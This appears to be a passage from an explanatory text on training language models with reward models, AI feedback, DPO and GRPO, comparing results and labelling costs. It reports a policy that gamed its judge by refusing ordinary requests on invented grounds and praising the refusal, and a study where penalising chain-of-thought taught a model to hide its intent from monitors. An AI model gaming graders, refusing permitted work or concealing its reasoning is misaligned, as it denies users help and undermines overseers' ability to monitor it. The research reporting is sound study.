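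The lead over an even split therefore shrank from 23 points to 11 on summaries, but only from 14 to 11 on helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues call the correction imperfect because it depends on the statistical model having learned the effect of length correctly. It may also be too harsh, since a policy that has learned to include an important extra fact will write longer summaries. Still, 61 per cent is the safer figure for how much the answers improved.

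For harmlessness, evaluators judged each answer separately, because the two answers in many pairs were equally safe. They rated 76 per cent of the trained policy's answers harmless, compared with 64 per cent for the SFT model. Correcting for length raised the trained policy's figure to 78 per cent.

Lee and colleagues also tried the method on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. After the length correction, however, the trained policies were not meaningfully better than the SFT model.

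*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested the loop on several sizes of PaLM 2, with PaLM 2 L as the judge. The judge compared each policy's summaries with those of an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 S. Training raised the win rate from 50 to 87 per cent for the S policy, from 34 to 78 for XS and from 16 to 48 for XXS. The judge had agreed with people on 77 per cent of a small sample of summaries, so these numbers are less certain than a human evaluation would be, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain such large gains at every size. On one other task, operating a phone's interface, training lowered the smallest policy's accuracy from 24 to 12 per cent.

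### A rater with one narrow criterion

The training loop works with any rater that can assign a numerical score to a finished answer. Roit and colleagues, mostly at Google, used a rater that checks only whether a source text supports a summary. It is an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Training it requires no human preferences about summaries because entailment datasets already exist.

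The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to "supported". A summary with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, and one with 0.1 gets −2.30. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward can be interpreted on its own, and its maximum is zero.

The classifier doesn't measure whether a summary is interesting or covers the main point. Roit and colleagues relied on the SFT model for those qualities, and used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to it. They trained Google's older T5 models on XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as a summary of the rest. These sentences often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a model that imitates them learns to make things up.

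Three people judged each summary of 100 test articles and answered "no" if they found even a slight fault:

| Summaries from | Fully supported by the article | Captures the main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum itself | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
| SFT model | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Policy with KL weight 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Policy with KL weight 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

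The margins of error are about five points. The policy with the weaker penalty doubled the share of supported summaries and did better on two qualities that the rater never measured. But the two policies also sampled at different temperatures, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. In separate tests that isolated it, a weaker penalty still produced more summaries that the classifier accepted. One drawback is that the policies learned to leave out some details that they might get wrong.

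The classifier accepted 94.7 per cent of the best policy's summaries, while people accepted 56.6 per cent. Some of this gap reflects how strict the people were, but the classifier also made mistakes. In one case it accepted a summary that called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He was an ambassador, but the article mentioned him without giving his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier sometimes relies on information from its own training instead of on the article. Training the policy can't remove unsupported claims that the classifier accepts, because the policy loses no reward for making them.

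### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a rater's score without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the SFT model writes n answers to a prompt, the rater scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Pace and colleagues tested their reward models this way, with 64 answers per prompt.

Best-of-n is easy to set up and needs no value model, but it uses extra compute on every request. With n at 64, the system writes and scores 64 answers to deliver one. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute once, during training, and afterwards the policy writes a single answer per request.

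Best-of-n also stays closer to the SFT model. If no two answers have exactly the same score, the KL divergence between the selected answers and the SFT model's ordinary ones is

log n − (n − 1) / n

For 64 answers this is about 3.2 nats. Reaching the 12 nats of the earlier example would take more than 400,000 answers per prompt. At any practical n, the rater's errors can therefore do less harm with selection than in a long training run, but selection also limits how much the answers can improve.

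Developers can also use the score to select training data. Roit and colleagues trained a supervised model on the 60 per cent of XSum examples whose summaries their entailment model accepted. People found 31.3 per cent of that model's summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3 per cent for the ordinary SFT model and 56.6 per cent for the model trained by reinforcement learning with the same rater. This is probably because filtering only removes bad examples written by other people, whereas reinforcement learning gives the policy low scores for its own mistakes.

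### How fresh the answers need to be

If the policy improves because it is scored on its own answers, then the age of those answers matters. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B.

Most of their runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a value model. Its loss for one pair is

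loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the reward model's score replaced by a measure of how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model, and β is a scaling factor. DPO can train on old answers because the policy doesn't need to have written them.

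In these experiments, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the answers the rater scored highest and lowest formed a pair. In offline training, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began. In fully online training, the current policy wrote new answers at every step. In semi-online training, the model writing the answers was updated only every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The team also ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline.

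The chat results below are from two public benchmarks, each judged by a version of GPT-4. For mathematics, the reward came from a program that checked the final answer against a stored one, rather than from Athene.

| Training | New answers | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | Updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
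| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Offline training helped, but training on fresh answers helped much more with the same rater. The answers didn't have to be completely fresh. In mathematics, updating the writer only every 100 steps scored 58.9, as good as updating it at every step. On chat, a gap of 100 steps made training unstable, and even a gap of 10 steps lowered the Arena-Hard score by several points. Less frequent updates let many machines write the answers for a whole interval in parallel.

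The two online methods performed about equally, with DPO ahead on AlpacaEval and GRPO ahead on Arena-Hard. Both chat scores come from language models acting as judges, and all the runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so small differences in the table don't mean much. The policies trained with Athene wrote increasingly long answers, because Athene tends to score longer answers higher. Lanchantin and colleagues accounted for this when choosing checkpoints, and AlpacaEval also corrects for length.

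Training for a rater's approval can damage skills the rater doesn't measure. When the team trained the policy online only on chat prompts, with Athene's scores as the reward, its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. In another run, the team mixed chat and mathematics prompts, using Athene to score the chat responses and the checking program to score the mathematics. That policy scored 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. The mixed run could last up to ten times as long as the chat run, which may explain some of its lead on Arena-Hard.

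### Algorithms in use in 2026

By 2026, GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had become the usual choice in published research on reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant method for training reasoning models, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a new mainstream. These researchers' descriptions don't establish what each large laboratory uses for its latest models.

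GRPO is appealing largely because it has no value model to train or keep in memory. Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post, with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Subtracting their average, 0.8, gives advantages of 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. The original version also divides these by the standard deviation of the scores. If the reward model scored every summary of this post 100 points higher, the average would also rise by 100 and the advantages would stay the same.

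REINFORCE also has newer variants, including RLOO and REINFORCE++, neither of which uses a value model. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE++ uses the average reward of the whole batch as its baseline, according to *MM-Doc-R1* (2026). A Bradley-Terry reward model can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt, and a batch average can't fully remove these constants, so what remains adds noise. Murphy's textbook-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covers both methods alongside PPO, GRPO and DPO.

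GSPO and DAPO are variants of GRPO. GSPO compares old and new probabilities for the whole answer instead of token by token, which *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) explains as a way to reduce noise. DAPO, from ByteDance, lets a token's probability rise by more than it can fall in one round, and changes how the program samples answers. Sampling matters because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers get the same score, which happens often with a right-or-wrong check and rarely with a reward model that outputs decimals.

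*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes GRPO as needing neither a reward model nor a value model. This is true when a program can check the answer, but for open-ended tasks a rater still has to supply the scores. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses GRPO with eight answers per prompt, a KL penalty and scores based on a list of criteria. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model as its baseline. Its method, which scores answers along several dimensions instead of one, won 56.5 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval after correction for length, compared with about 42 per cent for the baseline.

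## Raters that need no human preference labels

Most of the raters described so far learned from people's choices between answers. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of training a policy without such choices. In the first, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a large PaLM 2 model compares the two answers in each pair, and developers train an ordinary reward model on its judgments. In the second, direct RLAIF, a prompted rater replaces the reward model and grades each answer while the policy trains.

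Anthropic introduced RLAIF in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles. Its reward model learned from both human and AI preferences, which left open whether AI labels alone would be enough.

### How a model labels a pair

The labeller was PaLM 2 L, which Google had trained to follow instructions in general but not to judge these tasks. For Reddit summaries, the prompt began with the sort of guidance a human rater would get, explaining what coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality mean. Then came the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. The labelling program went through four steps:

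1. It asked the model to explain which summary was better. The explanation averaged 61 tokens.
2. It added the explanation to the prompt and ended the text at the point where the number of the preferred summary should come next.
3. It read off the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one.
4. It did all this again with the summaries in the opposite order, and averaged the two results.

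For the beach post, the model might give "1" a probability of 0.68 and "2" a probability of 0.17 when the first-date summary comes first, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.80 and 0.20. When the order is reversed, the first-date summary is number 2, and its rescaled probability might be 0.60. Averaging over the two orders gives a label of 0.70 for the first-date summary and 0.30 for the other.

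A human rater's label just names a winner, but this one also carries a degree of confidence, and the reward model's loss makes use of it:

loss = −0.7 · log σ(d) − 0.3 · log σ(−d)

Here d is the first-date summary's score minus the other's. The loss is lowest when d is about 0.85, where the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.70. With a single human label, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened. The 0.70 is the labeller's confidence, which may differ from the share of people who would prefer the first-date summary.

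### How well the labels matched people

Lee and colleagues compared the labels with human choices on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. For summaries, they tried three sizes of labeller and also counted how often each one chose the same position after the summaries had swapped places:

| Labeller | Agreed with the human choice | Chose the same position after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
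| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

They compared the 78.0 per cent with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement between people that Stiennon and colleagues measured, and concluded that the labeller does well in absolute terms. That comparison favours the labeller, because the test for summaries included only pairs on which the human rater had been highly confident, and those are presumably easier. On the two dialogue tasks, which had no such filter, the best prompts reached 69.1 per cent for helpfulness and 72.1 per cent for harmlessness.

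Changing the prompt made only a modest difference. With a one-line instruction and no request for an explanation, agreement on summaries was 76.1 per cent. Asking for an explanation raised it to 77.5 per cent, and adding detailed guidance raised it to 78.0. Worked examples helped on harmlessness but not on the other tasks, and eight of them lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8 per cent.

Averaging over 16 sampled explanations for each pair, instead of using the single most likely one, also lowered agreement, to between 72.8 and 76.2 per cent. The more randomly the model sampled, the lower the agreement. Mahan and colleagues gained accuracy from a similar vote, but they had trained their rater to reason about preferences.

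The labeller's explanations weren't always sound. In one post, the writer worried about losing a girlfriend who hadn't started college. The labeller rejected one summary for describing her as a graduate, but the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation". Preferring the other summary was still reasonable, because it was clearer.

### Preferring a position

A labeller that picks the same position after the two summaries are swapped has chosen a different summary. PaLM 2 XS did this on more than half the pairs, and in 99 per cent of those cases it chose whichever summary came second. PaLM 2 S also tended to choose the second summary, while PaLM 2 L tended to choose the first.

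Averaging over both orders cancels this bias, but it can also leave a label with no preference in it. Suppose PaLM 2 XS gives the second summary a probability of 0.9 regardless of which summary it is. Each summary gets 0.9 once and 0.1 once, so both average 0.5. This label is better than a wrong one, but it trains the reward model to score the summaries equally.

Newer judges still have the problem on difficult material. In *JudgePanel*, an Amazon study, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 hard pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B chose the same answer in both orders on 69 per cent of the pairs, and the most consistent of the other judges they tested did so on 79 per cent. On the easier pairs in RewardBench, the same models did so 89 to 94 per cent of the time.

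Position bias can also make accuracy look better than it is. Llama-3.3-70B judged 63 per cent of the JudgeBench pairs correctly in the ordinary test, but only 47 per cent correctly in both orders.

### What the labels did for the policy

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on PaLM 2 L's labels and another on the human labels, then ran the same reinforcement learning with each. People compared the resulting policies with each other and with the SFT model:

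| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Reward models trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human choices less often than those trained on human labels, by 5 percentage points on summaries and 8 on helpful dialogue. Even so, none of the uncorrected differences between the RLAIF and RLHF policies was statistically significant.

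RLAIF did better on harmlessness. People rated 88 per cent of its answers harmless, against 76 per cent for RLHF and 64 per cent for the SFT model, and the gap remained after correcting for length. But evaluators judged only whether an answer was harmful, so a policy could score well by declining to help.

The two summarising policies had somewhat different faults. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 for a writer who hadn't given one. The RLAIF policy was sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences, and ended several summaries with a question that wasn't in the post. These contrasts may be no more than impressions, because when people scored 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had written them, the differences weren't significant.

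Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit. A reward model trained on both produced a policy that beat the SFT model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for human labels alone in the same evaluation. The team suggests that a different mixture might work, such as one with many more AI labels than human ones, since it estimates that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human one.

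### Does the labeller have to be good?

The evidence is mixed on whether labels that agree more often with people produce better policies. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from PaLM 2 L, changing only the prompt used to produce the labels. The first set agreed with people 76.1 per cent of the time and the second 78.0 per cent. People preferred the summaries from the policy trained on the second set 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after the length correction, which is a surprisingly large effect for a difference of about two points in agreement.

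But when PaLM 2 XS did the labelling, with agreement of only 62.7 per cent, the resulting policy still beat the SFT model 68 per cent of the time. This is close to the 71 per cent for PaLM 2 L's labels, and both figures are 59 per cent after the length correction.

Results moved by several points between evaluations. The standard RLAIF recipe won 71 per cent of comparisons with the SFT model in the main evaluation and 67 per cent in the one that tested prompts. The RLHF policy's length-corrected win rate was 61 per cent in one evaluation and 67 in another. Differences of a few points therefore can't settle how much label quality matters. The PaLM 2 XS result still shows that a weak labeller can be useful. This may be partly because some of its mistakes cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs, leaving the reward model with a signal that is weak but usable on average.

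Errors don't cancel out when they all go in the same direction. Lee and colleagues warn that a labeller's biases can pass into the preferences it produces, and that reinforcement learning may then amplify those biases in the policy. They urge extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they think carefully trained human experts should be the standard.

### Grading each answer during training

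Direct RLAIF skips both the labelled pairs and the reward model. Whenever the policy finishes an answer, the program shows it to a prompted rater and asks for a score from 1 to 10, where 1 is awful and 10 is perfect. It reads off the probability of each score and takes the weighted average:

s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

Suppose the rater gives a summary of the beach post a probability of 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8. The weighted average is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Lee and colleagues then normalise the score to between −1 and 1. If the mapping is linear, with 1 becoming −1 and 10 becoming 1, the reward is about 0.36.

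The weighted average preserves differences that a single grade would lose. If another summary gets probabilities of 0.3 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.2 for an 8, its most likely score is also 7, but its average is 6.9 and its reward is about 0.31. Many of the policy's answers to one prompt will be similar in quality, so these small differences can supply much of the training signal.

A fixed range, unlike an unbounded Bradley-Terry score, also limits how much reward the policy can gain by moving away from the SFT model. With the same linear mapping and a β of 0.05, an extra nat of KL divergence increases the objective only if it raises the average grade by more than about 0.24. A policy that already averages 7.1 can gain at most 0.64 in reward, enough to offset the KL penalty for about 12 nats.

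Direct RLAIF calls the rater for every answer the policy generates, so the team used PaLM 2 XS to save compute. Standard RLAIF uses the large labeller only before reinforcement learning begins.

People preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 74 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent after the length correction. The fairest comparison is with the policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels, because only the source of the reward differs. People preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to that policy's 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after the correction. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the SFT model 66 per cent of the time. In that experiment the rater and the starting policy were the same model with identical parameters, so the model improved by training on its own scores.

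Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the advantage: a reward model loses some information when it is trained on the rater's preferences, and it becomes less accurate as the policy changes from the one whose answers it was trained on. Avoiding position bias may be a third reason. PaLM 2 XS often chose by position when it compared two summaries, which can't happen when a rater scores one summary at a time.

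### Choosing between two fresh answers

A prompted rater can also compare answers during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the current policy write two answers to each prompt, and PaLM 2 L chose the better one. They immediately updated the policy with DPO or a similar method that learns directly from pairs, then had the updated policy write the next two answers.

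This method needs neither a reward model nor a numerical grade, and the pairs are always recent. Human evaluators preferred policies trained this way to those trained with offline versions of the same methods about 66 per cent of the time on average. In a four-way comparison on Reddit summaries, people preferred the online DPO policy to the SFT, RLHF and RLAIF models 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

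The training goal was also easy to change. When the researchers asked the rater to favour shorter answers, the policy's answers shrank by about two thirds and were still better than the SFT model's. A developer using a trained reward model would have needed new labels, or at least a separate length penalty.

### Checking rules one at a time

A rater that gives a single grade from 1 to 10 has to decide how much accuracy should count against brevity or tone. Developers can instead write separate rules for what they want and check each one. In 2022, DeepMind wrote rules of behaviour for its Sparrow dialogue model and trained a model on human reports of violations. OpenAI later broke its safety policies into simple statements that a model could judge true or false, and combined the results into a reward.

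Writing good rules takes expertise, and *AutoRule* (2025) automates the task. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 256 preference pairs with the winners marked and asked it to justify each choice. They had it extract general rules from its reasoning and merge the duplicates, which cut the list to 1 or 2 per cent of its original length. In the main experiment, the preferences came from an AI model.

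During training, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers yes or no for each rule, and the rule score is the share of yes answers. A response that meets 80 per cent of the rules scores 0.8. To bring this to the same scale as the reward model's score, the researchers multiply it by 10 and subtract 7.5, which turns 0.8 into 0.5. They then add the two scores.

With the combined reward, a Llama-3-8B policy won 21.6 per cent of length-corrected comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training with the reward model alone gave 15.1 per cent, or 16.8 with settings tuned to control length. But the checker could approve an answer only if it was also concise, so the rules may not account for the whole improvement. The yes-or-no verdicts also varied. Over 100 repeated checks with random sampling, the more common verdict came up about 83 per cent of the time.

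### Judges trained to reason

Many newer raters are general language models trained further to judge. The rater in *JudgePanel* learned from written debates in which several models judged a pair of responses separately, argued where they disagreed and settled on a verdict. Qian and colleagues kept only the debates whose verdict matched a human label, about 8,500 of them, and trained Qwen3-14B to write out the whole discussion by itself.

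One debate is about how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both answers say 16 hours, and the first judge prefers the one with the clearer working. A second judge points out that the shirts dry at the same time, so both answers are wrong, and the final verdict is a tie. The trained model was right on 74.5 per cent of JudgeBench pairs, ahead of several judges five times its size. Its training still depends on human labels, first to filter the debates and then to reward correct verdicts in a further round of reinforcement learning. Qian and colleagues tested the model on fixed benchmarks.

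*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts such judges to a harder test, which is whether they can train a policy. The researchers, at Meta, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a proxy for true quality. It graded answers from 0 to 9, and they used its grades to train smaller judges built on Qwen3. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a policy, using the same kind of weighted average as direct RLAIF, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained policy's answers.

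The judges that didn't reason before grading failed this test. Policies trained against them ended up with nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

The policy also exploited a trained judge that was given a rubric, a list of criteria that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt. Rubrics raised the trained judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b only from 88 to 90, on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with a rise from 42 to 61 for an untrained judge.

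Judges that reasoned before grading seemed to do much better. Policies trained against them kept improving, as graded by gpt-oss-120b, until training ended. This worked only when the judge had first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and it worked best when the reasoning was long, at around 980 tokens per grade. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens were easier to exploit.

When the researchers read 100 answers from their most successful policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text praising the refusal. For example, when asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, it wrote no essay. Answers of this kind got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

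The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6 per cent, above the much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. Two policies trained from other models scored lower, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model. Even so, a high score from a second AI judge is weak evidence that a policy has improved if nobody has read its answers.

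Direct RLAIF succeeded under different conditions. Lee and colleagues also trained a policy against a prompted model's grades, but they kept a KL penalty, read some of the answers when choosing a checkpoint, and had people judge the results. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main runs and trained for up to 1,200 steps, which gave the policy plenty of time to exploit a weakness in the grader.

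### What the grader may read

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so developers have to decide whether the grader should see it. The PaLM 2 policies wrote only an answer, so this decision wasn't needed.

A policy that plans to cheat often states the plan in its chain of thought, so a grader that reads the chain of thought may catch more cheating. But once the reward depends on the chain of thought, training also changes what the policy writes there. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, so that it remains informative to a separate monitor.

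OpenAI adopted a policy against grading the chain of thought directly when it trains reasoning models. It later discovered that it had accidentally shown chains of thought to graders in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its investigation offered evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood Research also reports that Anthropic has had a similar problem, with chains of thought exposed in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for some of its models.

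A rule about what graders may read therefore needs a check that the training software follows it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That documentation could include a record of what each grader was able to see.

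## What automated rating costs compared with human rating

Developers pay for preference labels, usually once before training starts, and then for a score on every answer the policy generates. Human raters also slow training, because the training program can't update the policy until their scores arrive. AI labels make the preference data cheaper, but a trained reward model usually saves much more because people no longer have to score answers during training.

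### The price of one comparison

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated what it costs to have a model or a person compare two summaries of a Reddit post. For the model they used OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, although their own labeller was PaLM 2 L. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the model's explanation 61, and the model did the job twice, once for each order of the summaries:

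2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) = $0.057, or about $0.06

For the person they used the price of Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged $90 to $129 for 1,000 units of 50 words. The midpoint is about $0.11 a unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words:

304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

The human label therefore cost about eleven times as much. Lee and colleagues say they left out the costs of training human annotators and setting up the AI labeller, and the difference in price between experts and crowdworkers. Training annotators and hiring experts would raise the cost of human labels. A team pays to set up the AI labeller only once, so in a large collection this adds little to the cost of each AI label.

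The estimate also seems to count the prompt only once for each order, although the labeller processes it twice, first to generate its explanation and then to give its verdict. If the provider charged for both passes, an AI label would cost about $0.11, and a human label would cost only six times as much.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated a much wider gap when they built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator of human feedback that lets researchers test training methods cheaply. They prompted OpenAI's models to play 13 different annotators, and flipped a quarter of the verdicts at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6. For human labels, they hired 16 crowdworkers at a median of $21 an hour and paid about $3,000 for 10,000 instructions, or 30 cents each, which is 50 times as expensive. Their main comparison, $3,150 against $70 for an experiment, gives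 a ratio of 45.

Dubois and colleagues paid less for both human and AI labels than Lee and colleagues estimated, and their AI labels cost only a tenth of the estimate. They saved money by putting several comparisons into one prompt. The ratio of human to AI labeling costs therefore depends heavily on how a team writes its prompts and whom it hires.

Cheap labels from a model were good enough for choosing a training method. Dubois and colleagues ranked methods with simulated feedback and again with human feedback, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. A team can therefore compare methods using a model's labels, then buy human labels for the methods that look best.

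### Why a trained rater saves more than cheap labels

In the Reddit run of Lee and colleagues, eight passes through about 117,000 posts produced some 935,000 summaries to score. At the 2023 prices, the bill for one run would look like this:

| Who scores the summaries | What the developer pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 935,000 human judgements | $626,000 |
| A prompted rater | 935,000 model judgements | $56,000 |
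| A reward model trained on human labels | 92,000 human comparisons | $62,000 |
| A reward model trained on AI labels | 92,000 model comparisons | $5,500 |

These calculations are only illustrative. Both prices are for comparing two summaries, but training requires a score for a single summary. Direct RLAIF would cost less than the table shows, because its rater reads one summary with short instructions and writes no explanation. The figures for the reward models exclude the computing cost of training and running them.

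Training the reward model on human labels cuts the cost of rating by $564,000. Using AI labels instead saves a further $56,000, a tenth as much. A prompted rater that scores every answer also removes most of the original cost, but the developer has to pay for its scoring again in every new run, and teams usually need several runs to find good settings. Over ten runs, human rating would cost $6.3 million and the prompted rater $560,000, while the human labels used to train the reward model would still cost $62,000.

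Paying for labels only once also makes a good labeller easier to afford. Lee and colleagues point out that in standard RLAIF, even a model larger than PaLM 2 L needn't be prohibitively expensive.

But the saving depends on how long the labels stay useful. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million human comparisons, gathering new ones on the latest model's answers before each round of tuning to keep the reward model accurate. At $0.67 each, a million comparisons would cost $670,000, more than the hypothetical cost of having people score every summary in the Reddit run. Meta's conversations were longer than those in the open datasets, so the price per label may well have been higher.

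### Waiting for people

Apart from the expense, people are too slow to rate answers during training. The Reddit run took about 7,300 steps at 128 answers per step, and the steps have to happen in order. Even if 128 people were available day and night and each returned a judgement within two minutes, the run would spend about ten days waiting for them.

If a developer buys labels in advance, the wait comes before the run and can be even longer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes the market as of 2026, gives the example of a smaller contract worth about $500,000. The labelling firm delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The developer uses the early batches to correct the instructions and may have to throw much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

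The developer must first find an annotation firm with spare capacity and agree on detailed instructions. Annotators for mathematics and coding are in such demand that buyers must book them weeks ahead. If the model isn't ready in time, the firm may be unable to reschedule the work, and the team ends up paying for ratings of answers from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a final model. Many teams new to RLHF avoid the problem by using AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has trained.

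### The computing cost of the rater

Using a reward model requires computation, first to train it and then to run it, but no wages. Lee and colleagues trained their summary reward model on 92,000 preference pairs in two or three passes, so it processed roughly 370,000 to 550,000 answers. Training on an answer takes about three times as much computation as scoring it. By this rough estimate, training the reward model took somewhat more computation than scoring all 935,000 summaries.

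The rater accounts for at most about an eighth of the computation in a run. The policy, value model, rater and SFT model were all the same size. Updating the policy and value model takes about six times as much computation as scoring the same summaries, and checking the policy's divergence from the SFT model takes about as much as scoring. Generating the summaries adds more computation, which makes the rater's share smaller.

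Developers can reduce the cost of training the rater by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small matrices added to the model. Training normally needs memory for extra numbers about every parameter it changes, so changing very few parameters saves a lot of memory.

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared training reward models with LoRA and training all their parameters. On Reddit summaries, LoRA halved peak memory and made training 1.7 times as fast, with accuracy of 79.7 per cent against 78.7 for full training. Across the tasks, LoRA needed 43 to 74 per cent of the peak memory that full training used, and it trained 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. With the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS, it lowered accuracy on summaries from 75.4 to 73.2 per cent.

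LoRA doesn't reduce the compute needed for scoring, because developers add the small matrices into the model once training ends, leaving the rater as large as before. LoRA also sped up training less when the researchers applied it to the policy and the value model. On the Reddit task, that loop ran only 1.15 times as fast, probably because LoRA speeds up the learning step, which is only part of the loop.

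Automated rating can cost far more when the rater reasons before scoring. The best judges in Liu and colleagues' work wrote about 980 tokens per grade, which would come to over 900 million tokens for 935,000 answers. At GPT-4's 2023 price for output tokens, the reasoning alone would cost about $55,000 per run, nearly as much as the 92,000 human labels. Mahan and colleagues got their best accuracy from a majority vote over 32 reasoning samples, which would multiply the number of output tokens by 32.

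Long reasoning also brings back some of the delay. The rater generates tokens one at a time, so the training program may have to wait for the longest reasoning in the batch before it can update the policy.

### How far the 2023 ratio still holds

The ratio of eleven to one comes from prices in September 2023, and it isn't clear where the ratio stands in 2026. Lambert gives the price of a contract but not of a single label. A developer today would have to redo the calculation, and the result is sensitive to changes on both sides:

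| Change from the 2023 estimate | AI label | Human label | Human cost relative to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.057 | $0.67 | 12 times |
| Tokens cost a tenth as much | $0.006 | $0.67 | 117 times |
| The labeller writes 980 tokens instead of 61 | $0.167 | $0.67 | 4 times |
| Experts charge five times as much | $0.057 | $3.35 | 59 times |

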